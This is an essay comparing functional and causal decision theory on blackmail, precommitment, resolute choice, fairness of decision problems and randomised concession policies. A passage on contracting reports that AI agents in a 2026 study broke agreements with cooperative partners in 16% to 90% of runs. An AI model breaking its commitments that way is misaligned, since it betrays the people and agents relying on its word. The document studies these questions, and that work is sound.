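Yudkowsky and Soares do answer a related charge, that Fiona is deluded if she thinks she can control a mathematical function. They point out that in a deterministic world Carl can take only one act, yet he still has to imagine taking others in order to choose, so he and Fiona are in the same position as far as control goes. But philosophers have worked out in some detail how to reason about acts that Carl won't take, and nobody has done the same for outputs that Fiona's function won't give. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this question open, and Soares and Fallenstein also say that no fully satisfactory formal account exists.

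FDT has no general method for working out how a blackmailer's prediction would have differed if the target's decision function had given another answer. This matters little in mechanical blackmail, where the description of the case specifies how the prediction depends on the target's choice. It matters more with a real blackmailer, who may be relying on a hunch or on what people like the target usually do. Whether an FDT agent should pay him depends on how different his guess would have been.

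### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit discussed the same difficulty decades earlier in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a story he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. Even if the man opens it, the robber may well kill the whole family to stop them from telling the police about his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Neither threats nor torture can now get him to open the safe, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, although what he did under the drug's influence was irrational.

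Carl could accept all of this. The robber is still in the room and can change his plans, so taking the drug has good effects. In mechanical blackmail the drug would come too late, because the blackmailer can no longer stop the program.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, finds a moral version of the problem in nuclear deterrence. He describes a nation that can probably prevent a devastating attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since its rival would be likely to detect a bluff. But retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka argues that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it, because the intention itself deters the attack, whereas an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to.

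He then argues that a rational and morally good agent couldn't form the intention. She knows that if the attack came, she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and vowing to do it anyway wouldn't give her a reason to. To form the intention, she would first have to make herself less rational or less good. Carl faces the same obstacle when his own interests are at stake. He would like to intend to refuse blackmail, but he knows he would pay.

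Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, mentions two ways out of Kavka's paradox. Anthony Kenny concluded that forming the intention must be wrong, and David Gauthier that carrying it out must be right. Schwarz is closer to Kavka and Parfit. He calls it standard lore in decision theory that people are sometimes better off being irrational, and thinks this is no reason to call their acts rational. Fiona sides with Gauthier, at least with his 1984 view. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes that view as holding that if it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to do it, even when doing it makes the agent worse off.

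In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends the idea with a story about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help him. Gauthier thinks this happens because the farmers have misunderstood their reasons, and not simply because they are rational and can't bind themselves. He argues that someone who wants their life to go as well as possible should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the offers it allows them to make. Promising to help and then helping is the best overall course the farmer can choose, so Gauthier concludes that the farmer has sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

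Gauthier draws the same conclusion about Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Gauthier would still drink it, because only someone who is prepared to drink can form the intention and get the money. Levy rejects this in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, arguing that the rationality of the intention doesn't transfer to the act.

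Even if Gauthier is right about the toxin, his argument may not help someone who has received a threat. To allow people to break foolish promises, he proposed that they keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves them better off than if they had never made one. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, since she is a million dollars richer. But suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour goes on helping with it, and the neighbour stops helping anyway. If the farmer now lets the lane decay, he will be worse off than if he had said nothing and maintained it alone. By this test, carrying out a failed threat is normally irrational, and a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make the threat in the first place. MacIntosh (2013) accordingly distinguishes Gauthier's 1984 theory, which covered both threats and assurances, from his 1994 theory, which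 covers only assurances.

A resolution to refuse blackmail resembles a threat more than a promise, because if it works, it never has to be carried out. Suppose Fiona has resolved to refuse and the letter comes by mistake. Refusing will cost her $1,000,000, but without the resolution she would have lost only $1,000. Under the 1994 test, applied to this one commitment, she should pay. To justify refusing, she also has to count the far more likely outcome in which the letter never came.

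### Resolute choice

Economists and philosophers who study decisions over time distinguish two ways of dealing with a plan you will later want to abandon. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes a "sophisticated" agent as one who works backwards from what she will actually do later and considers only the plans she can carry out. If she knows she won't study tomorrow, playing today and studying tomorrow isn't one of her options. The same backward reasoning leads every competitor to enter the chain store's market. A sophisticated target knows she would pay once the letter came, so refusing isn't an option unless something will force her to.

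A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan and carries it out, even when abandoning it partway would leave her better off. Edward McClennen, who developed the idea, thought of it as cooperation between a person's present self and her future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the question of whether this is psychologically possible. It is especially hard under blackmail, because a person who has received a blackmail letter bears all the harm of a plan to refuse, while the benefits go to the versions of her who never received one.

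*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies resolute choice to AI agents that negotiate contracts. The researchers wanted a standard of rational behaviour for an agent that has signed a contract and could now gain by breaking it, and they prove that under certain conditions a resolute agent will comply. Suppose a supplier gains 30 by fulfilling a contract and 50 by taking the money and delivering nothing. The customer gains 30 if the supplier complies and loses 40 if he doesn't, and with no deal both get 0. If the customer can see which plan the supplier has adopted, the customer will refuse a supplier who plans to cheat. The supplier therefore does best by planning to comply and, being resolute, he then sticks to that plan.

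The proof requires the customer to know the supplier's plan, for example from his past conduct or, if both are AI agents, by simulating him. It also fails for small breaches. If the supplier could gain 35 by skimping and the customer would still come out 5 ahead, she would accept even knowing his plan, so a resolute supplier would plan to skimp. The AI agents that Sajja and colleagues tested were not reliably resolute. They broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, though instructions or incentives to keep them reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

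Resolute choice is easier to defend for contracts than for blackmail, as it was for Gauthier with promises. The supplier who complies gives up the extra 20 he could get by cheating, but he is still better off than if there had been no deal. Someone who refuses a blackmailer after receiving the letter has no such gain. So one can accept that an agent should honour its contracts without accepting that it should refuse blackmail.

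### Binding oneself beforehand

A CDT agent might avoid this dispute by binding itself before anyone threatens it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that Carl would pay for the chance to do so. If he were sure to meet the perfect blackmailer, he would pay up to $1,000 to make refusal unavoidable. With the blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time, he would pay up to $100. Schwarz suggests that giving a CDT agent a vengeful streak, so that it wants to refuse, could have much the same effect.

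Once Carl has bound himself, he does as well as Fiona against any blackmailer who takes the commitment into account. But if the letter comes by mistake, he loses $1,000,000, just as she would, and wishes he could get out of the commitment. The only difference is that he doesn't have to decide whether to pay. So anyone who thinks it was rational for Carl to bind himself has already accepted that a rational agent may knowingly risk ending up in the position Schwarz describes.

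This solution requires Carl to anticipate the threat and bind himself in a way he can't later undo. A firm resolution isn't enough, because when the letter comes he will reconsider it and pay. Fiona doesn't need to bind herself, and she can respond the same way to threats she had never imagined. Carl could try to cover unforeseen threats with a general commitment to act, from now on, as he would have wanted to bind himself to act. Soares and Fallenstein show that this doesn't cover cases where the blackmailer bases his prediction on something fixed before Carl made the commitment.

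They call their example retro blackmail. The stakes are the same as in counterfactual blackmail, but the researcher has a copy of the AI system's original source code. After he gets it, and before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can modify itself to refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, and uses the original code to predict whether the system will do so.

A CDT agent won't modify itself to refuse payment. Nothing it does now can change the prediction the researcher makes from its old code. If he predicts that it will modify itself, he won't release the virus, and the modification is unnecessary. If he predicts that it won't, he will release the virus, and the agent does better if it can still pay. So it leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. If the agent is certain that he will, it expects the modification to turn a loss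 of $100 million into a loss of $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay up to $49 million to prevent anyone from making the change. Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't solve the problem as long as the agent considers only what its policy will cause. An agent that reasons as Fiona does would expect the researcher's prediction to match whatever it decides, so it would modify itself, and the researcher wouldn't release the virus.

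## Can a decision theory be blamed for the threats it attracts?

Against a mechanical blackmailer who occasionally errs, Fiona loses $900 on average and Carl loses $1,000, which Yudkowsky and Soares count in FDT's favour. Critics of FDT focus on the few refusers who get a letter by mistake and lose far more than any payer. The two sides agree about what happens to everyone but disagree about whether to judge the theory by the average loss or by what happens to those refusers.

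### Two ways of keeping score

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, argues that once a person has to choose between submitting to blackmail and refusing, she fares "dramatically better" by following CDT. Fiona, who follows FDT, comes out ahead only if we also count the letters she never got. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count them, at least when they depend on the agent's dispositions. We would then be asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that has to do well over its lifetime. But he doubts that this is the right test of a theory of rational choice. In a 2019 reply to a reader, he said that a somewhat better test would compare how the theories do in many kinds of decision problem, ignoring how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, though he admits he can't prove that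 it is the better test.

Schwarz's test in effect gives every agent the same blackmail threats and compares their responses. The engineer would instead put every agent among the same blackmailers and count the threats each one receives as well as its losses. Only the engineer's test can detect whether a theory attracts threats, because in Schwarz's every agent receives the same number.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares decision theory to testing a medicine, where the experimenter has to decide what to vary. If the experimenter varies the act, everything the act can't affect is held fixed, including the blackmailer's letter, so paying saves $999,000. Varying the decision theory instead means starting the trial when the agent adopts the theory. The blackmailer's prediction is then one of the theory's effects, and Fiona's theory saves $100 on average. Greene favours varying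 the theory, since it would be odd for the more rational of two people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck to do worse because of her rationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He writes to her only if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Among people who get the letter, then, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. But paying does nothing about termites and only costs payers $1,000 whenever their houses are sound, so neither test can simply compare how people who get the letter end up. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, so its followers pay, while followers of CDT and FDT refuse. The letter isn't a threat, since the predictor has no power over the termites,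 but EDT attracts it, and supporters of CDT and FDT can both hold this against EDT.

Varying the theory doesn't always favour FDT. In an example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So an FDT agent has children and leads a much worse life than a CDT agent, who has none. A reader objected in 2022 that the two agents face different problems, because for the FDT agent the alternative to a miserable life is no life at all. But Greene's trial would begin when the son adopts his theory, which is too late to affect whether he was born, so by that standard FDT only makes him miserable.

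Schwarz argues that even over a whole lifetime, how decision theories rank depends on the environment. Suppose somebody punishes FDT agents by giving them only bad options, while giving CDT agents excellent ones. An engineer who knew this would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", in which an agent picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. This is usually a terrible rule, but it beats every other theory if a predictor rewards only the agents who follow it. To exclude such cases, they restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory, though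 they have no formal test of fairness.

Greene proposes a similar condition, that the rules for rewards and punishments must not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn nothing about how good CDT is. Similarly, if somebody poisoned all the patients who received a flu treatment, that wouldn't make the treatment worse than a placebo.

Blackmail by a predictor passes this test, because the blackmailer cares only whether the target will pay, not why. If Carl had bound himself to refuse, or were so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay, the blackmailer would leave him alone too. The problem is still fair if the blackmailer infers that the target will pay from hearing that she follows CDT, as long as he would change his mind on learning that she had bound herself to refuse. It would be unfair if he blackmailed every CDT agent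 whether or not he expected them to pay.

A similar dispute began with Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one, and you may take both or only the closed one. She has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the closed box, and usually leaves with $1,000. Some defenders of CDT say the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards anyone who predictably takes only the closed box, whatever their reasons.

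Schwarz thinks this notion of fairness is "tailored to FDT". If outcomes "depend" on behaviour whenever behaviour is evidence for them, EDT will often win. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't control. She can say the same about a blackmail letter that has already arrived.

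In 2022 a reader proposed settling the matter by treating decision problems like the short tests that programmers run on code. The theory would be a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem would be a program that takes the strategy and returns a score. Every such test is fair, because the score depends only on the strategy and not on which theory produced it. The reader claimed that FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT had failed every test in his post.

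Part of the claim for FDT is close to a truism. If results depend only on an agent's policy, and the agent can work out what each policy would bring, nobody can do better on average than an agent that picks the best one. But it is hard to work out what a policy would bring if the agent isn't going to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares run into this difficulty in a footnote about a game in which somebody has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on the player's act, but Fiona always loses and Carl may win. They think this is unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

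### The rock that asks for $9

An opponent may have good reason to care how a player came to have a policy. A driver may likewise treat a boulder differently depending on its origin, swerving for a natural one but not for one that somebody pushed. Christopher King uses this kind of distinction in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* to argue that no agent does best in every problem.

His example is a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose your opponent is an LDT agent. If you follow CDT, your opponent foresees that you will settle for $1, so it names $9. If you are an LDT agent too, you can't expect more than $5, because you both reason in the same way and there is only $10 to share. But if a rock with "$9"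 painted on it plays in your place, the LDT agent sees that the rock's number will never change, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9.

You can't profit from this by imitating the rock. If you resolve to ask for $9, or build a robot that always does, the LDT agent will see why you did it and refuse to settle for $1. King concludes that only a natural rock can win this way.

He then extends the argument to any agent X. When X plays against the $9 rock, it either always asks for $1 or sometimes asks for more.

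| Against the $9 rock, X | Problem in which X does worse | X's average | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| always asks for $1 | Playing against X | At most $5 | The $9 rock, which gets $9 |
| sometimes asks for more | Playing against the $9 rock | Less than $1 | A rock that always asks for $1, which gets $1 |

Whatever X does, there is therefore a problem in which something else does better. King had defined rationality as winning, so by that definition nobody is rational in every problem. He still thinks LDT is probably the best theory so far, and suggests that one might drop the definition and call LDT rational.

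The proof doesn't measure how much X loses. An X that always yields to the rock gets at least $4 less than the rock would in the same position. An X that yields just under five times in nine leaves the rock with slightly less than $5 on average, and gives up only about 44 cents when it meets a natural rock. If this X gets close to $5 against its own copy, the rock no longer does better than X against that copy. So some agents lose much more than others in King's problems, even though each does worse than something else in at least one problem.

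One commenter replied that the game isn't fair because the payoff depends on the algorithm behind the demand. The LDT opponent gives $9 to a rock but not to a person who asks for the same amount. The commenter compared this to a game that pays nothing to anyone who has ever used LDT and $100 to everyone else. King answered that if playing against an LDT agent isn't a fair problem, then LDT isn't a fair agent. Praising LDT for its record in fair problems would be like calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race. His proof still works if we admit an agent only when playing against it is an admissible problem. He added that anyone who means to follow a theory should expect to meet others who follow it.

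The commenter was right that King's game falls outside the fair class, since two players who make the same demand get different results. But King's answer shows how much the restriction leaves out. It is sensible for a bargainer to ask where the other side's demand came from, and many bargaining problems between sophisticated agents will include a bargainer who does. If we exclude all those problems, we can infer little from success in the fair class about who will do well in them. Blackmail remains in the class when the blackmailer only wants to know whether the target will pay, so the case for refusing him isn't affected.

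Others questioned whether the rock really wins. One commenter compared calling it more rational because it did better in this game to calling it rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because that ticket won. King replied that the LDT agent isn't gambling, because it knows the game and its opponent. The commenter then argued that a rock has no preferences and gains nothing from $9, and that if somebody painted the number on it to exploit the LDT agent, that person is the real player. King's post already rules out a painter by requiring the rock to be natural. How to respond to a threatener who disguises himself as a rock is a separate problem. The objection about preferences is easy to answer, because the proof would work equally well with a person who likes money and has always, for no particular reason, asked for nine of everything.

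A third commenter said that a rational agent should have to do as well as any other agent would in its place, not as well as its opponent, and noted that a $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock. King replied that his proof already makes this comparison. A $9 rock gets more against X than X does against itself, and the $1 rock does better against the $9 rock.

Some readers saw nothing new in the result, since one can design an environment to defeat any given agent. King thought it refuted a more specific belief, that an LDT agent would never regret its theory because it could always copy a better one. In this case the agent would do better if it had always been a rock, but turning itself into one doesn't help because its opponent treats a copy differently from a natural rock.

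### Problems that treat everyone alike

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without an opponent who cares about the player's origins. In the example, XDT stands for any decision theory, and you may take only one of two boxes. You know that the transparent box contains $1,000, and that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it.

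If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while someone who ignores it and takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while someone who ignores it and takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a theory that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better.

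Everyone who faces this problem finds the same boxes and gets the same money for the same choice, so it doesn't punish people for following XDT. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends, but not who will choose or which theory they follow. A defender of CDT can complain that Newcomb's predictor gives people who take both boxes worse options, but that complaint doesn't apply here.

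*Problematic Problems for TDT*, an earlier forum post, aimed similar problems at timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. A variant from a follow-up discussion, which treats TDT and CDT alike, shows that an agent can do as well as its situation allows and still get less than another agent. The predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind. A TDT agent leaves it and averages $500,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $1,000 more, because its closed box is just as likely to be full. But TDT agents would get only $1,000 if their theory told them to take both boxes, while CDT agents would average $1,000,000 if theirs told them to take one, which is why one commenter called the CDT agent's choice a "stupid mistake".

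Skalse considers a similar defence of XDT, that it may be right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Fiona would reason in the same way. But someone who follows a different theory and takes the $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the chooser already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how this makes sense unless the two people are really facing different problems.

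Skalse distinguishes three senses in which agents can face the same problem. The problem can be physically the same, with the same options and consequences, it can look the same to the agents, or the agents can also have the same beliefs. People who know they follow XDT can predict their own choice, so they may assign different probabilities than other people do to each outcome, given each act. If a comparison is valid only between people with the same beliefs, Skalse's boxes don't show that any theory outperforms XDT.

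Supporters of FDT would lose a lot by using this defence. Skalse notes that it also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. It does the same in mechanical blackmail. Before any letter comes, Carl expects one because he knows that he would pay, while Fiona expects none because she knows that she would refuse. If different beliefs make their problems different, then Fiona hasn't outperformed Carl either.

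### Blame over a range of problems

Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every admissible problem. If so, losing in one problem doesn't show that a theory is worse than its rivals. Greene proposes to judge theories by their average results over the problems being studied. This requires specifying those problems and how often each comes up. To judge a theory by the threats it attracts, we have to start with a population of threateners rather than a fixed set of threats, because the number of threats an agent receives is part of what we want to measure.

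Suppose a shopkeeper lives among ten extortionists who can perfectly predict whether she would pay. Each demands 10 only if he predicts she will pay, and would burn down her shop, a loss of 50, if she refused. If she follows CDT and hasn't committed in advance to refusing, she pays all ten and loses 100. If she follows FDT, they predict that she would refuse, so none of them threatens her.

Now suppose some extortionists make the same demand of everybody, and she can't tell them from the others. With two of these indiscriminate extortionists, a policy of refusing costs her 100 and paying costs 120, so an FDT agent refuses. With three, refusing costs 150 and paying costs 130, so an FDT agent who knows the numbers pays, just as a CDT agent would. The FDT agent loses no more than the CDT agent in either case.

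The result can change if we instead add people who hate FDT and burn down the shops of anyone who follows it. With one of them and the ten predictors, the FDT shopkeeper loses 50 and the CDT shopkeeper still loses 100. With three, the FDT shopkeeper loses 150. An engineer building an agent to run a shop in the town with three has to count these people and should choose CDT. Someone who wants to know which theory reasons better about threats can leave them out, for the same reason that a drug trial leaves out the poisoner. Even without them, the CDT shopkeeper loses 100 in a town of predictors but does as well as anyone in a town where every extortionist makes the same demand of every shopkeeper.

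## Can an agent give in sometimes without rewarding the threat?

If a shopkeeper pays less than one time in six, an extortionist who knows only the odds has no reason to threaten her. If someone threatens her anyway, by mistake or because he threatens everyone, paying occasionally spares her some of the harm. Yudkowsky proposed this kind of policy for bargaining, and Samin set it out for threats in general. The target decides what outcome would be fair, and gives in to demands for more just rarely enough that the other side does worse by making them.

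### Finding the rate

The rate comes from the formula for *q*\*. In bargaining, the alternative to an unfair demand is to ask for a fair share, so *B* becomes the payoff from doing that. Take a Proposer in the ultimatum game who offers $4 of the $10. He keeps $6 if the Responder accepts and gets nothing if she refuses, so *G* = 6 and *c* = 0. If she thinks an even split is fair, *B* = 5 and *q*\* = 5/6. By accepting slightly less than five times in six, she holds him to an average of slightly less than $5, and she averages about $3.33 herself. A flat refusal would have brought her nothing. If he offers $1, the limit is 5/9. (The agent that yielded to King's $9 rock just under five times in nine was following this policy.)

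To get "slightly less", Yudkowsky raises the fraction to the power 1.01, so the Proposer's average payoff falls a little further with each dollar he holds back. A reader of Samin's post had thought of a simpler rule, accepting a share with a probability equal to that share.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: accepted | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Simpler rule: accepted | Responder's average |
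|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 40% | $1.60 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 30% | $0.90 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 20% | $0.40 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 10% | $0.10 |

Under the simpler rule, the Proposer's best offer is still $5, but the Responder then rejects half of all even splits. The reader also noted that the rule is hard to apply to other threats. In Chicken, for example, nobody offers a share from which to calculate a probability.

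A Responder who chooses a rule to favour herself can end up with less than an even split would give her. In the comments on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an account of somebody using the policy at work, one reader asked why the Responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. The Proposer's best reply would be to offer her two-thirds of the money. She would accept that offer only four times in nine, and would average $2.96.

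The Proposer can protect himself in the same way. Yudkowsky suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise to a Responder who accepts nothing under $9. By holding out, she then gets $4.50 on average instead of the $5 she could have had.

### What the policy saves

In Chicken, a driver who goes straight gains 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash, and the fair value of the game is 2. So *q*\* = (2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 97%. A target who swerves slightly less often than *q*\* loses about 3.8 on average against a driver who will go straight whatever she does. She would lose 100 if she never swerved and only 1 if she always did, but always swerving would give other drivers a reason to go straight too.

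She can swerve so often because one crash wipes out what the other driver gains from many successful threats. The shopkeeper can't give in as often, because the extortionist loses only 2 by burning her shop. If she pays slightly less than one time in six, she loses about 43 on average when somebody threatens her anyway, compared with 50 if she always refuses. The table shows how this would change if he lost more by burning the shop.

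| Extortionist's cost of burning the shop | Highest safe rate of payment | Her average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 17% | 43 |
| 10 | 50% | 30 |
| 100 | 91% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10.4 |

The policy makes a large difference in mechanical blackmail, where publishing the secret costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. Suppose he can foresee only the odds that Fiona will pay, and she pays 999 times in 1,000. He would expect to lose a dollar by threatening her, so he doesn't. If he threatens her by mistake, she expects to lose about $2,000, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose if she always refused. If such mistakes happen 0.09% of the time, her average loss falls from $900 to $1.80. Her policy looks much less insane than always refusing, though one time in a thousand she still has to accept ruin over a demand for $1,000. A CDT agent that had not bound itself would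 ignore the dice at that point and pay.

Schwarz's blackmailer, who asks for a single dollar, may lose nothing by revealing the secret. If so, the safe rate of giving in is zero, and a policy of giving in only at that rate doesn't help his victim.

Fiona must also throw the dice after the blackmailer has made his choice. Otherwise he might learn the result before choosing, like the extortionist who bought the shopkeeper's answer in advance. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), a paper on games in which one player commits first and the other responds, draws this distinction between committing to a random choice and randomly choosing what to commit to.

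### Different ideas of fairness

The policy came from a problem about honest disagreement. In 2013, Yudkowsky published *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, in which two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they always cooperate, each gets 12, and if they always defect, each gets 8. One program thinks 12 each is fair, but the other sincerely thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11. If neither gives way, both get 8, but if the first does, it rewards agents for having ideas of fairness that favour themselves.

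Yudkowsky's solution was an outcome such as 10 for the first program and 11 for the second. Both do better than 8, but the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting an equal split, so it gains nothing by rejecting that split. In general, an agent can accept an unfair bargain if the other side gets less than it would from a fair one. Each agent might list the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair, say 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on until an outcome appears on both lists.

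A commenter proposed a lottery instead. The first program would accept the 11–13 split with 80% probability and otherwise defect. The second would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and the first would average 10.4, so both would do better than with 10 and 11. Someone objected that the second program loses nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness. The commenter replied that the first program could lower the odds of accepting so that the second averages a little less than 12, which is the policy Samin describes.

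A rival proposal by Stuart Armstrong shows why that small penalty matters. He suggested giving each program what the other considers its fair share, which here means 11 for the first and 12 for the second. Nothing the second program claims can then raise its own payoff. But if it claimed that 14 for itself and 9 for its partner was fair, it would still get 12 and its partner would drop to 9. Another commenter noted that some agents might do this out of spite, and that even a tiny loss to themselves would deter them. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining method can always capture every possible mutual gain and also leave agents with no reason to lie about what they want.

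Both sides can lose a lot when each overestimates what it deserves. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes the 2013 idea, describes two players who would each get 1 by cooperating fully and 0 by defecting. Each believes it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and it reduces what it will let the other have by a tenth of its own shortfall from 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, so they lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had because they disagree about what is fair.

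Making disagreement less harmful can also encourage larger demands. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a friendly AI bargaining with a hostile one called Clippy, which expects the friendly AI to back down if the only alternative is a ruinous conflict. If Clippy agreed to use descending lists, the friendly AI would have less to fear from disagreement and might ask for more, so Clippy declines. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have asked for if Clippy had declined, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment. According to the post, other agents also might not adapt their demands to a policy of randomised refusal, because they may prefer to commit themselves first.

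None of these proposals defines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumed in 2013 that some "magical" solution would determine it, partly because there is no natural unit for comparing one agent's gains with another's. This matters less in extortion, where the target can set *B* to what the extortionist would have had if he had left her alone.

### Uncertainty about the other side

The target also has to know *G* and *c*. Samin advises her to refuse if she knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise to give in at a rate she is sure is too low to encourage the threat. If the shopkeeper knows only that burning her shop would cost the extortionist between 2 and 10, she should assume 2 and pay less than one time in six, although the true limit might be as high as one in two.

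This caution matters because the policy gives threateners a new reason to lie. An extortionist normally wants his targets to think that carrying out the threat would cost him little, since that makes the threat more believable. But if a shopkeeper follows this policy and already believes he will carry out the threat, he wants her to think it would cost him a lot. If he convinced her that arson would cost him 100, when it really costs him 2, she would pay about 91% of the time and he would expect to gain 8.9.

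A seller can also underestimate a buyer's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller responds to a low price by offering half as many paperclips at that price. The buyer loses nothing by haggling if he can get the other half next door at the same price.

How often a target can give in without rewarding the threat also depends on the other targets, if the demander can't tell them apart. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which leaves a Proposer $4.90 on average, but a few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, which leaves him $6.30. Yudkowsky calculates that once more than one Responder in 14 is a dove, the Proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. The other Responders then have to refuse $3 more often to keep $5 the better offer for him.

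He suggests that this may be why people are so harsh on low offers. They accept $3 only 45% of the time, though they could accept it 71% of the time and still discourage a Proposer who faced only people following the rule. People who score highly on a test of whether they stop to check their first intuition are too lenient at $4. They accept it about 92% of the time, so a Proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 but only $4.95 by offering $5.

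### Second offers

The calculations for the ultimatum game assume that a refusal ends the bargaining. If the Proposer can try again, he can open with a demand for $9. Samin works through a case in which the Responder accepts this demand half the time and otherwise takes an even split. The Proposer averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = $7, and the Responder averages $3.

This goes wrong because the Proposer now gets $5 after a refusal instead of nothing. In the formula, that makes *c* equal to −5, and *q*\* = (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0. A Responder who would accept a fair second offer therefore can't safely accept an unfair first offer at all. If there were only a 50% chance of a second offer, *c* would be −2.5 and she could safely accept the $1 up to 38% of the time.

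Refusing to consider any further unfair offers doesn't solve this, because the Proposer's second offer in Samin's case is fair. Samin recommends turning down every opening offer from someone who might improve it, explaining the policy, and throwing the dice only over a final offer. A reader objected that people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, such as having tried their next-best alternative and found it disappointing, or having learned something about what the goods are worth. Refusing to reopen talks would lose those deals, and the reader knew of no rule that would allow them without also inviting tactical low offers.

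An extortionist can exploit the same weakness by repeating his demand. If the shopkeeper throws a die each time he asks, and he can keep asking without burning anything, she will eventually roll a six and pay. To prevent this, she has to throw once and apply the result to every later version of the same demand.

### Proving that the dice are real

A target who claims to randomise has a reason to cheat, because she would like others to believe that she refuses 3% of the time while she actually gives in every time. A reader of Samin's post wondered how anyone could follow the policy in public without being accused of gambling with lives, and suggested that published statistics on past responses might work instead of throwing dice on live television.

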